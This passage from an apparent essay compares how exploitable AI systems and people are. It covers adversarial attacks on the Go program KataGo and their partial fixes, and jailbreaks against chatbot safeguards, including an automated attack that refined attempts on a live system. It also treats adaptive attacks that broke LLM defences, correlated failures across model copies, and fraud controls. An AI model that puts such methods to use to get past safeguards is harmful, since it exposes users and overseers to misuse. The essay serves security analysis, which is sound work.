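The defence also weakened the program's ordinary play. The original KataGo won 66% of its games against the hardened program when both used 4,096 visits. The researchers had accepted some loss of strength in exchange for robustness, but a Go player choosing a program to practise with might not. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* describes a similar loss in image classifiers, where a defence against altered images reduced accuracy on unaltered ones from 99.43% to 94% on one set of pictures of faces.

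Each version of the program could usually still beat the earlier adversaries, probably because its training data still included games against them. A forum commenter had predicted that the program might instead forget how to avoid rings in one corner while learning to avoid them in another, so that attacker and defender would repeat the same cycle forever.

### Changing the network

The third defence that Tseng and colleagues tested, a vision transformer, also lost to a cyclic attack. The attack used little computing power in absolute terms, but 467% as much as the victim. By that measure the transformer looks far more robust than the other programs, mainly because it had so little training. It was trained for 563 GPU-days, while the original cyclic adversary, on which the new attack was based, had taken 2,223. Adapting that adversary to the transformer took about 409 more.

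The table lists the results for all three defences.

| Defended program | Attack | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computing power as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on rings, May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| Trained on rings, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Trained on rings, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Trained on rings, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
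| Trained on rings, May 2024 | Larger rings | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Trained on rings, May 2024 | Larger rings | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of defence | Ninth adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of defence | Ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of defence | Outside adversary A | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds of defence | Outside adversary B | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

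More search helps the program in every case, but improving its results takes more additional search against the strongest adversaries than against a copy of itself. A program that could find its own mistakes by searching longer would not have this difficulty.

The compute used over the nine rounds is more encouraging. Training the program to resist each new adversary took 282 GPU-days in total, while training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. *Adversarial policies in Go* calls defending against any fixed attack "quick and easy". Anyone who wants to sell a robust program still has to do both kinds of training, because the program can't train on an attack until somebody finds it. An attacker needs only one attack that the defenders missed. Tseng and colleagues think the defence might eventually work with a more efficient way of generating varied attacks, or with training methods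 that keep a population of different opponents.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

These experiments did not test the strongest KataGo available at the time. The project began releasing a larger kind of network in May 2024, but Tseng and colleagues kept using the older kind because the new one would have required changes to their software.

KataGo has changed a good deal since then. According to its training site, the first official release to support transformers came out on 29 July 2026, with transformer networks that are stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. In late August, the project began using them to generate its practice games. In September, it reported that training was going well, but that the transformers were probably weaker than they should be because of problems in how they were trained.

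The updates report progress in strength and speed, but none mentions cyclic attacks. An earlier transformer lost to such an attack, so the new design alone is no reason to think the weakness is gone. But that transformer was small and had much less training than KataGo's. The 75% and 56% win rates from 2024 therefore may not apply to the program people download today. How much effort it would take to beat the 2026 version is unknown.

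### Would a professional fall for it twice?

Kosoy granted that there might be an easy way to trick a Go professional, but thought that professionals "probably wouldn't fall for it twice". Another participant in the thread added that human experts would either remember losing to a trick or hear about it from others. KataGo's network doesn't change between games, so Pelrine could keep beating it with the same trick.

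A person who remembers being fooled still has to work out what went wrong. In his 2000 match against Kramnik, Kasparov faced the Berlin Defence four times and drew all four games. He was the strongest player in the world and had a team of helpers, but he didn't find an answer during the match. The following year he beat Kramnik in the same opening at a tournament in Astana. Kosoy is probably right about one-move traps, which a professional would recognise as soon as they had worked, but a deeper idea can keep working for weeks, even against an expert who knows it is coming.

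Outside games, the best evidence comes from the phishing study at UC San Diego Health, where employees who clicked on a simulated phishing link could be shown a lesson about it on the spot. Ho and colleagues found that the trained group's failure rate was only about 1.7 percentage points lower than that of employees chosen at random to get no lessons. The difference should have been much larger if people learned much from being fooled. The hospital system's compulsory annual course didn't seem to help either, since employees who had taken it recently failed about as often as those who had taken it long before.

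One reason is that few people paid attention to the lesson. In about three quarters of cases, people spent a minute or less on it, and many closed it at once. Those who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fall for later emails, although people who finish such lessons may already be more careful.

This study doesn't quite refute Kosoy, because the emails differed. Someone caught by a fake holiday policy might well recognise the same email a month later and still fall for a fake message about a parking ticket. The hospital's employees resemble KataGo, which learned to resist the attacks it had met but kept losing to variations. Tseng and colleagues point out that an amateur who understands one ring can defend against the others, but people don't seem to generalise nearly as well about email.

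Some people do fall for almost the same trick repeatedly. In 2023, a US jury convicted Patrice Runner of running a mail fraud in which letters offered the help of supposed psychics. Over about twenty years, the scheme took more than $175 million from over 1.3 million Americans. Prosecutors said anyone who paid once received dozens more letters, and some victims paid dozens of times. Fraudsters also sell one another lists of past victims, and some buyers pose as lawyers or officials and offer to recover the lost money for a fee.

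Such cases overrepresent victims who don't learn, because fraudsters keep writing to the people who keep paying, while those who learn from their first mistake drop off the list and attract no attention. The average loss in the Runner case was about $135, which suggests that most victims didn't pay for long. Still, the cases show that being cheated doesn't reliably make someone hard to cheat, particularly if the victim never realises it happened, whereas a Go player would almost certainly notice losing a ring of stones.

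### When the community learns

Communities of experts can learn even if the individual victim doesn't. Top chess players publish their games, so every rival can study a new idea within a day of its first win. Troy Hunt wrote about the email that fooled him, which gave thousands of readers a chance to recognise the next one. This seems to be a stronger version of Kosoy's point, because it doesn't depend on the victim being clever or attentive. But somebody has to notice the trick and be willing to talk about it, and people who lose their savings to fraud are often too ashamed to tell even their families.

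KataGo also has a community that learns from its losses. Players reported the rings that fooled it, researchers disclosed the gift attack, and the developers added the positions to its training. The program itself learned nothing during the games it lost, so a human professional looks much better at learning by comparison. The difference between the KataGo project and the world of professional Go is smaller, and is mostly in how long a trick keeps working before somebody deals with it.

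Tseng and colleagues also suggest a "stateful" defence, which would detect when an opponent seems to be searching for an exploit and update the program during the search. This would reduce the advantage of rehearsal, because the attacker's copy would no longer stay fixed. But it would only work if the attacker had to practise on a copy the defender controlled.

### The advantage of a software update

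Defenders of parity can fairly reply that a repair to a program reaches every user who updates it and needs no further attention from them, while an organisation has to train each new employee from the beginning, and people forget. After the attacks of late 2023, KataGo's developers cut one attack's win rate from 65% to 3% for everybody who installed the new network. In Ho and colleagues' study, employees improved by less than two percentage points after individual lessons.

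People and AI systems each have an advantage in recovering from exploits. People may learn from one bad experience, whereas KataGo needed at least eight GPU-days of extra training in each of the nine rounds. But once developers repair a system, they can distribute the fix far more reliably than people can pass on a lesson. How much this helps depends on whether new exploits remain easy to find. If attackers need only another 293 GPU-days to get past each repair, users will always be waiting for the next repair.

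Software security offers some hope that exploits in AI systems will become harder to find. The 2023 essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* observes that the major operating systems almost certainly still contain holes that would let an outsider take control of a computer, but that most attackers can no longer find one. In machine learning, by contrast, it described exploits as often "alarmingly easy", and said that every defence had either been broken or not yet been seriously attacked.

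Chatbots' safeguards against dangerous requests show signs of improvement. In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, reported that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had examined, but that this had become much harder for some systems. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find a general method of defeating one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another model released about six months later. That is roughly a fortyfold increase, but the comparison covers only two models and one kind of request, and the institute found that the strength of safeguards varied widely.

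Training attackers and defenders together also seems to help language models. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) tests a model trained this way against four attack methods that adapt to their target. The attacks succeeded between 45% and 62% of the time against the original model and between 7% and 25% against the defended one. The improvement was greatest against attacks written in readable language, which the defence was mainly designed to stop. Because these success rates are for a fixed set of methods, they don't show how much more effort a determined attacker would need.

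Many earlier defences worked against known attacks but failed against new ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined 12 recent defences for language models, most of which had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. KataGo similarly looked safe against each old adversary but lost to the next one.

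In February 2026, researchers at the AI Security Institute described an automated attack on some of the strongest safeguards in commercial use, including one that had withstood thousands of hours of attempts by human testers. The attack's only feedback was whether the safeguard had blocked each attempt, but it eventually got through by refining its attempts on the live system. It set off many alarms in the process, and the researchers recommended that companies look for suspicious patterns across large numbers of requests as well as judging each one separately.

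A company that runs its own model can see failed attacks, so it can catch an attacker who is still practising, close the account and fix the weakness before anyone has a working exploit. Wang and colleagues practised on a downloaded copy of KataGo, where its developers couldn't see their failed attempts. The claim that exploits against AI are no easier to find than exploits against people is weakest for programs like KataGo that attackers can download, and more plausible when attackers have to practise where the model's owner can see them.

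## How identical copies and speed multiply one exploit

The parity argument's fourth premise is that a successful exploit against an AI system does no more damage than one against a person. This is plausible in Go, where either player loses one game to a trick. But a company that replaces 1,000 clerks with AI will probably install 1,000 copies of one system, and a trick that works on one copy is likely to work on the rest. Copies can also work much faster than clerks, so the trick may succeed many times before anyone notices.

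### A thousand clerks and a thousand copies

Suppose a fraudster sends a forged invoice to 1,000 clerks, and each has a 1% chance of paying it, independently of the others. On average, 10 clerks pay. The standard deviation, which measures how far the number typically strays from its average, is

√(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 3.1

so the fraudster can expect somewhere between 3 and 20 payments. The chance of more than 30 is less than one in ten million.

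Now suppose the company uses 1,000 copies of an AI system that always respond alike, and that one forged invoice in 100 fools them. The average is still 10 payments per invoice, but 99 invoices in 100 produce none and the other produces 1,000. The standard deviation is 1,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 99.5 payments.

A company that could absorb 50 forged payments but not 1,000 would face little risk of ruin from the clerks, but with the copies it would face a 1% risk each time a new forgery arrived. Clerks also expose one another's mistakes, since about 990 of them don't pay and any of these might ask what the invoice is for. When the copies are fooled, they all pay, so none is left to question the invoice. This is an extreme case of correlated failure, in which several systems tend to fail on the same inputs, so their errors don't cancel or expose one another.

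The averages match only if the fraudster picks invoices without testing them. Someone who can test 300 of them on a private copy has about a 95% chance of finding one that works, and can then send it to the whole fleet. This raises the average from 10 payments to about 950. Testing invoices on a few clerks wouldn't help in this example, because every invoice fools 1% of clerks.

Real copies are less uniform. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two copies can respond differently to the same text. Copies in use also have different instructions and earlier conversations. Suppose one forgery in 50 fools each copy half the time, and the others never work. The average is again 10 payments, but a working forgery now produces about 500 instead of 1,000, and the standard deviation falls from 99.5 to 70, still far above the clerks' 3.1. Randomness does little to stop an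 attacker who can keep trying, because a trick that works half the time has a 94% chance of working at least once in four attempts on the same copy.

### What ten copies are worth as judges

The same arithmetic shows how much a group of copies knows. Suppose N judges answer the same questions, and r is the correlation between the errors of any two of them. If r is 0, one judge's mistake says nothing about whether another will make it too. If r is 1, they are always wrong together. Write σ² for the variance of one judge's errors. The variance of the group's average error is then

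σ² × [1 + (N − 1)r] / N

A group of M independent judges would have a variance of σ²/M. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the group is worth:

effective number = N / [1 + (N − 1)r]

As N grows, this approaches a limit of 1/r. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a limit of this kind for panels of language-model judges. If r is 0.5, a panel of any size provides no more evidence than two independent judges.

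The table gives both results for several correlations. The second column uses the forged invoice example, in which 1,000 clerks or copies make an average of 10 payments whatever the correlation.

| Error correlation r | Standard deviation of payments | Ten judges are worth | A thousand judges are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 31.6 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.396 | 62.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
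| 0.679 | 82.0 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 99.5 | 1 | 1 |

Even a small correlation between judges makes a large group much less informative. At r = 0.1, a thousand judges provide less information than ten independent ones.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a crowd of AI traders is wiser than one. Four small language models from different developers each answered questions about common misconceptions, choosing between a true answer and a false one. Repeated runs of the same model had an error correlation of 0.679, which makes ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Runs of different models had a correlation of 0.396, at which ten judges would be equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

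The researchers also let copies of one model bet against each other in a simulated prediction market, where the price of an answer rises as traders buy it. A single copy chose the right answer 70.2% of the time. A market of ten copies chose correctly 67.6% of the time and a market of 40 did so 69.6% of the time, so the extra copies produced no detectable improvement. The effective number stayed between 1.41 and 1.48 as the market grew from five copies to 40.

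Developers control a model's randomness with a setting called temperature. When Begin and colleagues raised it from 0.3 to 1.0, the correlation between copies fell from 0.845 to 0.536 and accuracy barely changed. At 1.5 the correlation was 0.213, but accuracy had dropped from 71% to 62%. Giving the copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no detectable loss of accuracy. Running a second model alongside the first helped most.

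Most of these models have seven to nine billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and questions about misconceptions may produce unusually similar errors. The experiment also measured correlations only for ordinary mistakes. An input deliberately chosen to fool every copy could produce a higher correlation.

### Different models, the same mistakes

If copies share weaknesses, an obvious remedy is to buy models from several developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) tested how much the available models differ. It used the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and those of 71 models to about 14,000 questions on another. For each pair of models, it measured how often they chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

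When two models on the first leaderboard both missed a question, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second leaderboard the figures were 60% and 33%. Models agreed more often if they came from the same company or had the same basic design. But one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, and the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

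These percentages can't go into the effective-number formula. They measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, whereas r measures whether they tend to be wrong on the same questions. The comparison with random choice also somewhat overstates how alike the models are, because some wrong answers are much more tempting than others. Two students who had never met would presumably agree on wrong answers more often than chance too.

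Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured agreement between models after correcting for tempting wrong answers. They had 38 models answer the questions in ten sets of tests five times each, then compared all 703 pairs of models. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how attractive each question's wrong answers were, and subtracted the agreement this would produce. On the resulting scale, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is the most possible.

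They then tested whether models that are less alike share fewer failures. To measure how alike two models are, they compressed the models' written answers to a separate set of open-ended prompts. A compression program can store two texts together in less space if they follow similar patterns. The researchers adjusted this measure to remove similarity due only to how often each character appeared. Excess agreement on wrong answers fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the most different. Choosing dissimilar models therefore roughly halved the excess, but even the most different pairs shared more mistakes than chance would explain. Choosing models whose answers differed in meaning made almost no difference, with excess agreement of 0.141 and 0.139 at the two extremes.

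*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.391 among nine language-model judges, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

None of these experiments gave people the same tests, so they don't show that people's errors are less alike than models'. The closest comparison with people comes from research that Kim and colleagues cite, which found that language models' responses to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did. That is evidence about originality and may not apply to mistakes.

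### Do better models fail together more?

Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models agree more on their wrong answers, even when they come from different companies and have different designs. Begin and colleagues traced part of the similarity between copies to preference optimisation, a training stage in which developers show a model pairs of answers and push it towards the preferred one. In one model family, this stage raised the error correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a large one.

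Improving a model can make its copies' errors more alike, but it also makes errors rarer. If each of two copies is wrong with probability p, and r is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both are wrong is p² + r·p(1 − p). The large version's error rate fell from 32.1% to 21.9% during preference optimisation. By this formula, the chance that two copies were both wrong fell from about 20% to 18%, even though their errors had become far more alike. In the small version, where accuracy improved by only about two percentage points, the chance rose from about 25% to 29%. A higher correlation is therefore a warning sign, but whether it outweighs the gain in accuracy depends on the case.

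Accuracy can also mislead buyers who each look only at their own results. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that two firms can do worse by sharing an algorithm than by using their own evaluators, even if the algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator. The term "monoculture" comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a region's crop if every field contains the same plant, but their result holds even without an attack or a similar shock.

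Two firms can hire worse applicants when they share an algorithm than when they use separate, less accurate evaluators. In a small example, three applicants are worth 10, 8 and 0 to an employer. A sound ranking lists them in that order, and a faulty one moves the best applicant to last place. The firms take turns hiring the highest-ranked person still available. If each firm has its own independent evaluator, who produces a sound ranking 60% of the time, at least one ranking is sound 84% of the time. The firms then hire the two good applicants, worth 18 in total. If both rankings are faulty, they hire the applicants worth 8 and 0, so the average total is 16.4. If both firms use one algorithm that is right 70% of the time, the average is only 15, because they both use the same faulty ranking when it is wrong.

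Shared systems aren't always worse, since an algorithm that was right more than 84% of the time would beat the two evaluators in this example. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that, under certain assumptions about ranking errors, each firm can be better off using the algorithm whatever the other does, even though both would do better if neither used it. A firm that tests the algorithm by itself would see only the improvement.

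Kim and colleagues simulated a larger job market with real résumés. Twenty firms advertised the same job, each ranked the applicants with a randomly chosen language model, and each interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked them independently and at random. Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable, so the 20% isn't an error rate, but it shows how little protection twenty separate decisions give when the models rank applicants similarly.

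Companies have ordinary reasons to accept this risk. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) note that agents are usually all built on the same model, because making them different takes resources and makes the system harder to maintain and less predictable. They warn that a single malicious input could then trigger all the agents at once, and that the agents' agreement would make the result look reliable.

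### One attack on several Go programs

The cyclic attack on KataGo allows a more direct test, because it is a real exploit and can be tried on other strong Go programs. Wang and colleagues ran their adversary against two of them, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, without any further training. They estimated that both programs searched deeply enough to play at a superhuman level.

| Victim | Games | Adversary's wins | Win rate |
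|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 973 | 97.3% |
| Leela Zero | 132 | 8 | 6.1% |
| ELF OpenGo | 142 | 5 | 3.5% |

There is reason to doubt that the flaw belongs to KataGo alone, although one forum commenter at first took this as evidence that it does. In the thread where Wu explained his theory of miscounted liberties, Tony Wang pointed out that someone who beat the world's top-ranked human in 3.5% of games would be rated in the world's top 250. The programs are stronger than any human, so the adversary's results against them should indicate at least a top professional's skill. Yet the adversary loses to Wang, a weak amateur, so it must be winning some other way. The game records show that it won by capturing rings.

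The test also put the adversary at a disadvantage, because when it looked ahead, it still predicted KataGo's replies rather than those of its actual opponents. Wu instead set up ring positions by hand for Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a third program, MiniGo, and all three misjudged them about as badly as KataGo did. He thought the adversary's win rates were lower mainly because it had trained only against KataGo, though the programs' different styles might also make rings easier or harder to set up.

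People can make the adjustments that the adversary couldn't. Pelrine beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move with the same general plan he used on KataGo, and Wang and colleagues report that other players have since used the attack on ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. An attacker might therefore find a weakness in a program that anyone can download, then use it on a private one. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer that also lost far more often once they adapted the adversary to it.

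By these figures, running a variety of programs still gives some protection. Suppose 1,000 Go servers each play one game against the original adversary. If they all run KataGo, about 973 lose. If a third run KataGo, a third Leela Zero and a third ELF OpenGo, about 356 lose. A mixed fleet would limit the damage until someone adapted the attack, but it would give much less protection against an attacker prepared to spend time on each program.

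An attack that worked on the newest version of KataGo also worked well on a version from partway through its training, but not on a much earlier one. Wang and colleagues therefore think each version has some weaknesses of its own. A company that ran several versions of a model side by side might gain a little protection, but it would have to keep weaker versions in service.

### When every trader reads the same false news

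Wang and colleagues warn that failures like KataGo's could have dire consequences in automated trading and driverless cars. In trading, a mistake that hardly moves a price when one trader makes it can move the price a long way when every trader does.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models 64 invented market situations and recorded what each would buy or sell. They then removed the part of each response that sensibly corrected a wrong price, such as buying an underpriced share, and compared the rest. The remaining behaviour was correlated between models, and more so between capable ones. Whether two models came from the same company made no detectable difference.

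If r is this correlation and σ² is the variance of one model's leftover behaviour, the variance of the average over N models is

(1 − r)σ²/N + rσ²

Only the first term shrinks as more models join. This is another form of the effective-number formula. For these seven models, σ² was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010, so even a very large crowd would be equivalent to only about two independent traders.

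Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in which a share's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Some traders bought and sold at random, and the rest were copies of one language model. When the copies had an accurate estimate of the share's value, adding more of them made the price follow the true value more closely, because they all pushed it in the right direction.

In another version, every copy received eight comments in each round claiming that the estimate was 25–30% too high. Now the price error grew with the number of copies, reaching five to seven times the baseline when they made up the whole market. Every order had pushed the price towards the true value when the comments were harmless, but with the false comments only 68% of one model's orders did so, 54% of another's and 42% of the third's.

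This experiment comes closest to showing an exploit that spreads through a whole group of capable systems, but it is a simulation with only three runs of each condition. It shows that similar agents can turn one false message into a large collective error. The comments were unanimous and told the copies to trade on the lower figure. No people took part, and human traders who read only the same false news might also have sold, so the experiment doesn't show that people would have resisted the message.

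### What speed adds

Copies multiply an exploit by the number of victims, and speed multiplies it by the number of times each victim falls for it. A simple formula puts these together:

expected loss before correction = agents exposed × attempts per hour on each × success rate × loss per success × hours until correction

Here "agents" can be people or AI systems. The table uses an invented fraud that costs $100 each time it succeeds. Clerks can handle two fraudulent requests an hour, while AI agents can handle 20.

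| Case | Agents | Attempts per hour on each | Success rate | Hours until correction | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 1,000 | 2 | 1% | 10 | $20,000 |
| Copies, fooled as often as clerks | 1,000 | 20 | 1% | 10 | $200,000 |
| Copies, trick tested beforehand | 1,000 | 20 | 50% | 10 | $10 million |
| Same trick, central fix after one hour | 1,000 | 20 | 50% | 1 | $1 million |
| Same trick, central fix after six minutes | 1,000 | 20 | 50% | 0.1 | $100,000 |

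In the second row, the copies are no more gullible than the clerks, as in the parity argument, but they lose ten times as much because they work ten times as fast. In the third row, the attacker has found a trick that works in half of the attempts, and the copies lose 500 times as much as the clerks.

Fixing the system after one hour would prevent 90% of the $10 million loss, and fixing it after six minutes would prevent 99%. Even then, the company would lose five times as much as it would with the clerks. To match the clerks' loss, it would have to stop the fraud within 72 seconds, by which time about 200 payments would have gone out.

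If the clerks take 500 working hours, or about three months, to learn of the fraud, they lose $1 million at $2,000 an hour, as much as the copies lose if someone repairs them within an hour. The parity argument's fourth premise can therefore hold for a fast fleet, provided that the speed of correction rises by the same factor as the speed of work and the success rate combined. In this example, the copies would have to be corrected 500 times as quickly as the clerks.

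Real losses wouldn't grow at a steady rate, because an account eventually runs out of money and an attacker may not be able to send 20,000 requests an hour. The formula also leaves out how likely people are to notice the fraud. Copies that make 10,000 bad payments an hour should be easier to catch than clerks who make 20, as long as somebody is watching the totals. If the only check is whether the agents agree, the larger fraud could be harder to see. Reid and colleagues illustrate this with an invented bank whose five fraud-detection agents all run on one model. A new scheme fools all five, the system reports high confidence because they agree, and the fraud continues until human auditors find the pattern.

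### People fail together too

Defenders of parity can object that the 1,000 clerks would not really be independent, because people share habits, news and weak points. For example, most people missed the hidden information on deceptive websites, and most radiologists missed the gorilla.

The phishing campaigns at UC San Diego Health allow a rough estimate of the correlation. If an attacker picks at random between the emails that fooled 1.8% and 30.8% of recipients, an employee has a 16.3% chance of falling for the one that arrives. Because everyone is more vulnerable to the same email, two employees' mistakes have a correlation of about 0.15, even if nothing else connects them. By the effective-number formula, the entire workforce is then equivalent to only six or seven independent judges. These two emails differ sharply, so the correlation across all ten would probably be lower, but it is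 unlikely to be zero.

This objection is right about the clerks, and it weakens the starkest version of the comparison. People and copies differ in degree, with r at perhaps 0.1 for the employees and between 0.5 and 0.85 for copies at ordinary temperatures. These numbers come from very different tasks, so they are only a loose guide. The share of targets that resist an attack seems more important. The more successful email failed with 69% of its recipients, any of whom could have warned the others, while the cyclic adversary failed in fewer than 3% of its games against KataGo.

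Mass fraud can do a lot of damage by exploiting weaknesses that people share. But it took about twenty years for Patrice Runner's psychic-letter scam to bring in $175 million, or roughly $1,000 an hour. The hypothetical fleet in the table would lose $175 million in about a week if nobody intervened.

AI is now speeding up attacks on people too, and an attacker can use it to make up for human slowness by contacting more people. One operator could use AI persuaders like those Hackenburg and colleagues tested to run many conversations at once, which raises the number of people exposed in the loss formula. If the clerks' other figures stayed the same, a fraud that reached 500,000 people would cost $10 million in ten hours, as much as the trick the attacker had tested on the copies.

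But AI does less to raise the number of attempts on each person, because people still need time to read each message and decide how to respond. If the victim is an AI agent that reads and acts in seconds, that limit is removed too. If attackers and victims are both automated, every term in the formula before the last can grow, and only the last term, the time until correction, can still limit the loss.

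### Repairing the whole fleet at once

Being identical makes copies dangerous, but it also makes them easy to repair, since one update can reach all of them. A company with ten different models would have to find out which ones a trick affects and fix each separately. This is the best defense of uniform fleets, and the table shows how large the benefit can be.

The value of a fast repair depends on how long it lasts. With a six-minute response, each new exploit costs the invented company $100,000. If attackers need a year to find another, the company might reasonably accept that loss. If they find one every week, the annual cost is $5.2 million, and the speed of each repair matters less than how hard the next exploit is to find. KataGo's history is discouraging, because Tseng and colleagues beat every repaired version they tested. Even after a shared update fixes one flaw in every copy, the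 copies still share their remaining flaws.

Using several models limits what one ready-made attack can do, as the Go results show, but it slows down the repair. Which matters more depends on whether the company can notice a failure before the damage is done. A fleet that handles reversible, closely watched transactions may be better off with a single model that can be updated quickly. If the fleet can do irreversible harm within a minute, a six-minute fix helps little, so the company has more reason to use several models or slow its agents down.

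## How institutions catch human errors, and whether AI has an equivalent

The clerks in the forged-invoice example worked alone, and nobody could stop a payment once a clerk had approved it, but few companies work like that. The parity argument's fifth premise is that people are right to rely on human experts despite their exploitability, and that whatever makes this reasonable is available for AI systems too. Relying on experts is reasonable largely because other people check their work. A company can give an accountant access to its bank account because one fooled accountant usually can't send all the money to a stranger.

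Schneier and Raghavan, who compared chatbots with fast-food workers, treat institutional checks as a separate layer of human defence, on top of instinct and social norms. Having procedures to follow and a manager to ask lets a worker deal with strangers all day. If they are right, a test that compares one person with one AI model leaves out part of the person's protection, as well as any protection a company could build around the model.

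### One forged payment request

Suppose a clerk at a furniture maker gets an email that seems to come from the firm's timber supplier. It says the supplier has changed banks and asks the clerk to send $80,000 to a new account. This is a common fraud, known as business email compromise, and the FBI puts losses from it at $3 billion in 2025. The company can still avoid the loss in several ways.

1. The clerk gets suspicious. This takes some knowledge of how the supplier normally behaves, time to think, and a boss who won't punish a late payment.
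2. The clerk calls the supplier back. The number has to come from the company's own records, because a number in the email will reach the fraudster.
3. A manager adds a second signature. This helps only if the manager looks at the evidence for the payment and doesn't just see that the clerk has approved it.
4. The banking software caps the first payment to any new account at, say, $20,000. The cap requires no judgement, but the clerk must not be able to raise it or split the payment into four.
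5. The bank holds the transfer. Somebody has to raise the alarm before the fraudster moves the money on.
6. An auditor compares the payments with the supplier's own statements. The auditor needs records that the clerk couldn't alter, and shouldn't report to the people under examination.
7. Insurance covers some of the loss, and the police may catch the fraudster. Neither stops the payment, though the threat of prison may discourage the next attempt.

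Above all, each check has to be able to succeed when the clerk has failed. The chance that a forged request gets past all of them is

P(1 fails) × P(2 fails, given that 1 failed) × P(3 fails, given that 1 and 2 failed) × …

Suppose the email fools one clerk in ten, the callback misses one forgery in ten, the manager misses three in ten and the bank misses half. If these failures are independent, the fraudster succeeds 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15% of the time. Now suppose the clerk calls the number in the email, and the manager signs whatever the clerk has approved. Both checks then fail every time the clerk is fooled, so the fraudster succeeds 0.1 × 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 5% of the time, about 33 times as often, even though the company's procedures are the same on paper.

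In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer, and suspected phishing. The employee then joined a video call with deepfakes (AI-generated imitations) of the officer and other colleagues, took them for real, and sent the fraudsters about $25 million. The employee had rightly suspected the message, but the fraudsters also controlled the video call that served as a second check.

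Banks can sometimes recover a payment after everyone else has failed to stop the fraud. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* describes how a team set up in 2018 sends the details of a fraudulent transfer to the receiving bank and asks it to freeze the account. In 2025 the team handled 3,900 incidents involving $1.16 billion and froze $679 million, or 58%, according to the news site Security Point Break (2026). These figures cover only fraud that somebody noticed and reported, so the share frozen across all fraudulent transfers must be lower.

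### What fraud investigators find

*Occupational Fraud 2026*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for investigators, is the largest study of how organisations catch fraud. It covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The fraudsters were insiders, such as employees who billed their own company for work that nobody had done. The figures therefore don't measure how often outsiders fool honest clerks, but companies use many of the same signatures, limits and audits against both kinds of fraud.

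The median fraud went undetected for 12 months and cost $104,000. The median loss was $40,000 for frauds detected within six months and $1.1 million for those that lasted more than five years.

Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, internal audits 15% and reviews by managers 13%. No other method exposed more than 5%, even though outside auditors examined the financial statements of 83% of the victims. Employees sent 55% of the tips, customers 21% and suppliers 11%. The people who noticed something odd and spoke up often had no formal duty to check anything.

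A company that replaces most of its accounts department with AI agents can keep its auditors, but it loses many of the people who might have reported something suspicious. The agents won't fill that role unless somebody sets them up to report suspicious requests and assigns someone to read the reports.

Victims that had certain controls in place lost less and found the fraud sooner:

| Control | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Months to detection with it | Months to detection without it |
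|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise audits | $74,000 | $149,000 | 8 | 16 |
| Management review | $84,000 | $186,000 | 10 | 18 |
| Active monitoring of data | $70,000 | $150,000 | 9 | 16 |
| Job rotation or compulsory holidays | $65,000 | $128,000 | 8 | 12 |
| Hotline for tips | $100,000 | $150,000 | 12 | 17 |

Compulsory holidays are in this table because they force a second person to do the fraudster's job for a week or two, without the fraudster there to explain away anything strange.

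These differences don't prove that the controls work, because companies that pay for surprise audits are probably better run in other ways. Small companies have far fewer controls than large ones, but size can't explain much of the difference, since the median loss at small companies was only slightly higher. Each investigator also chose to describe the largest case they had worked on.

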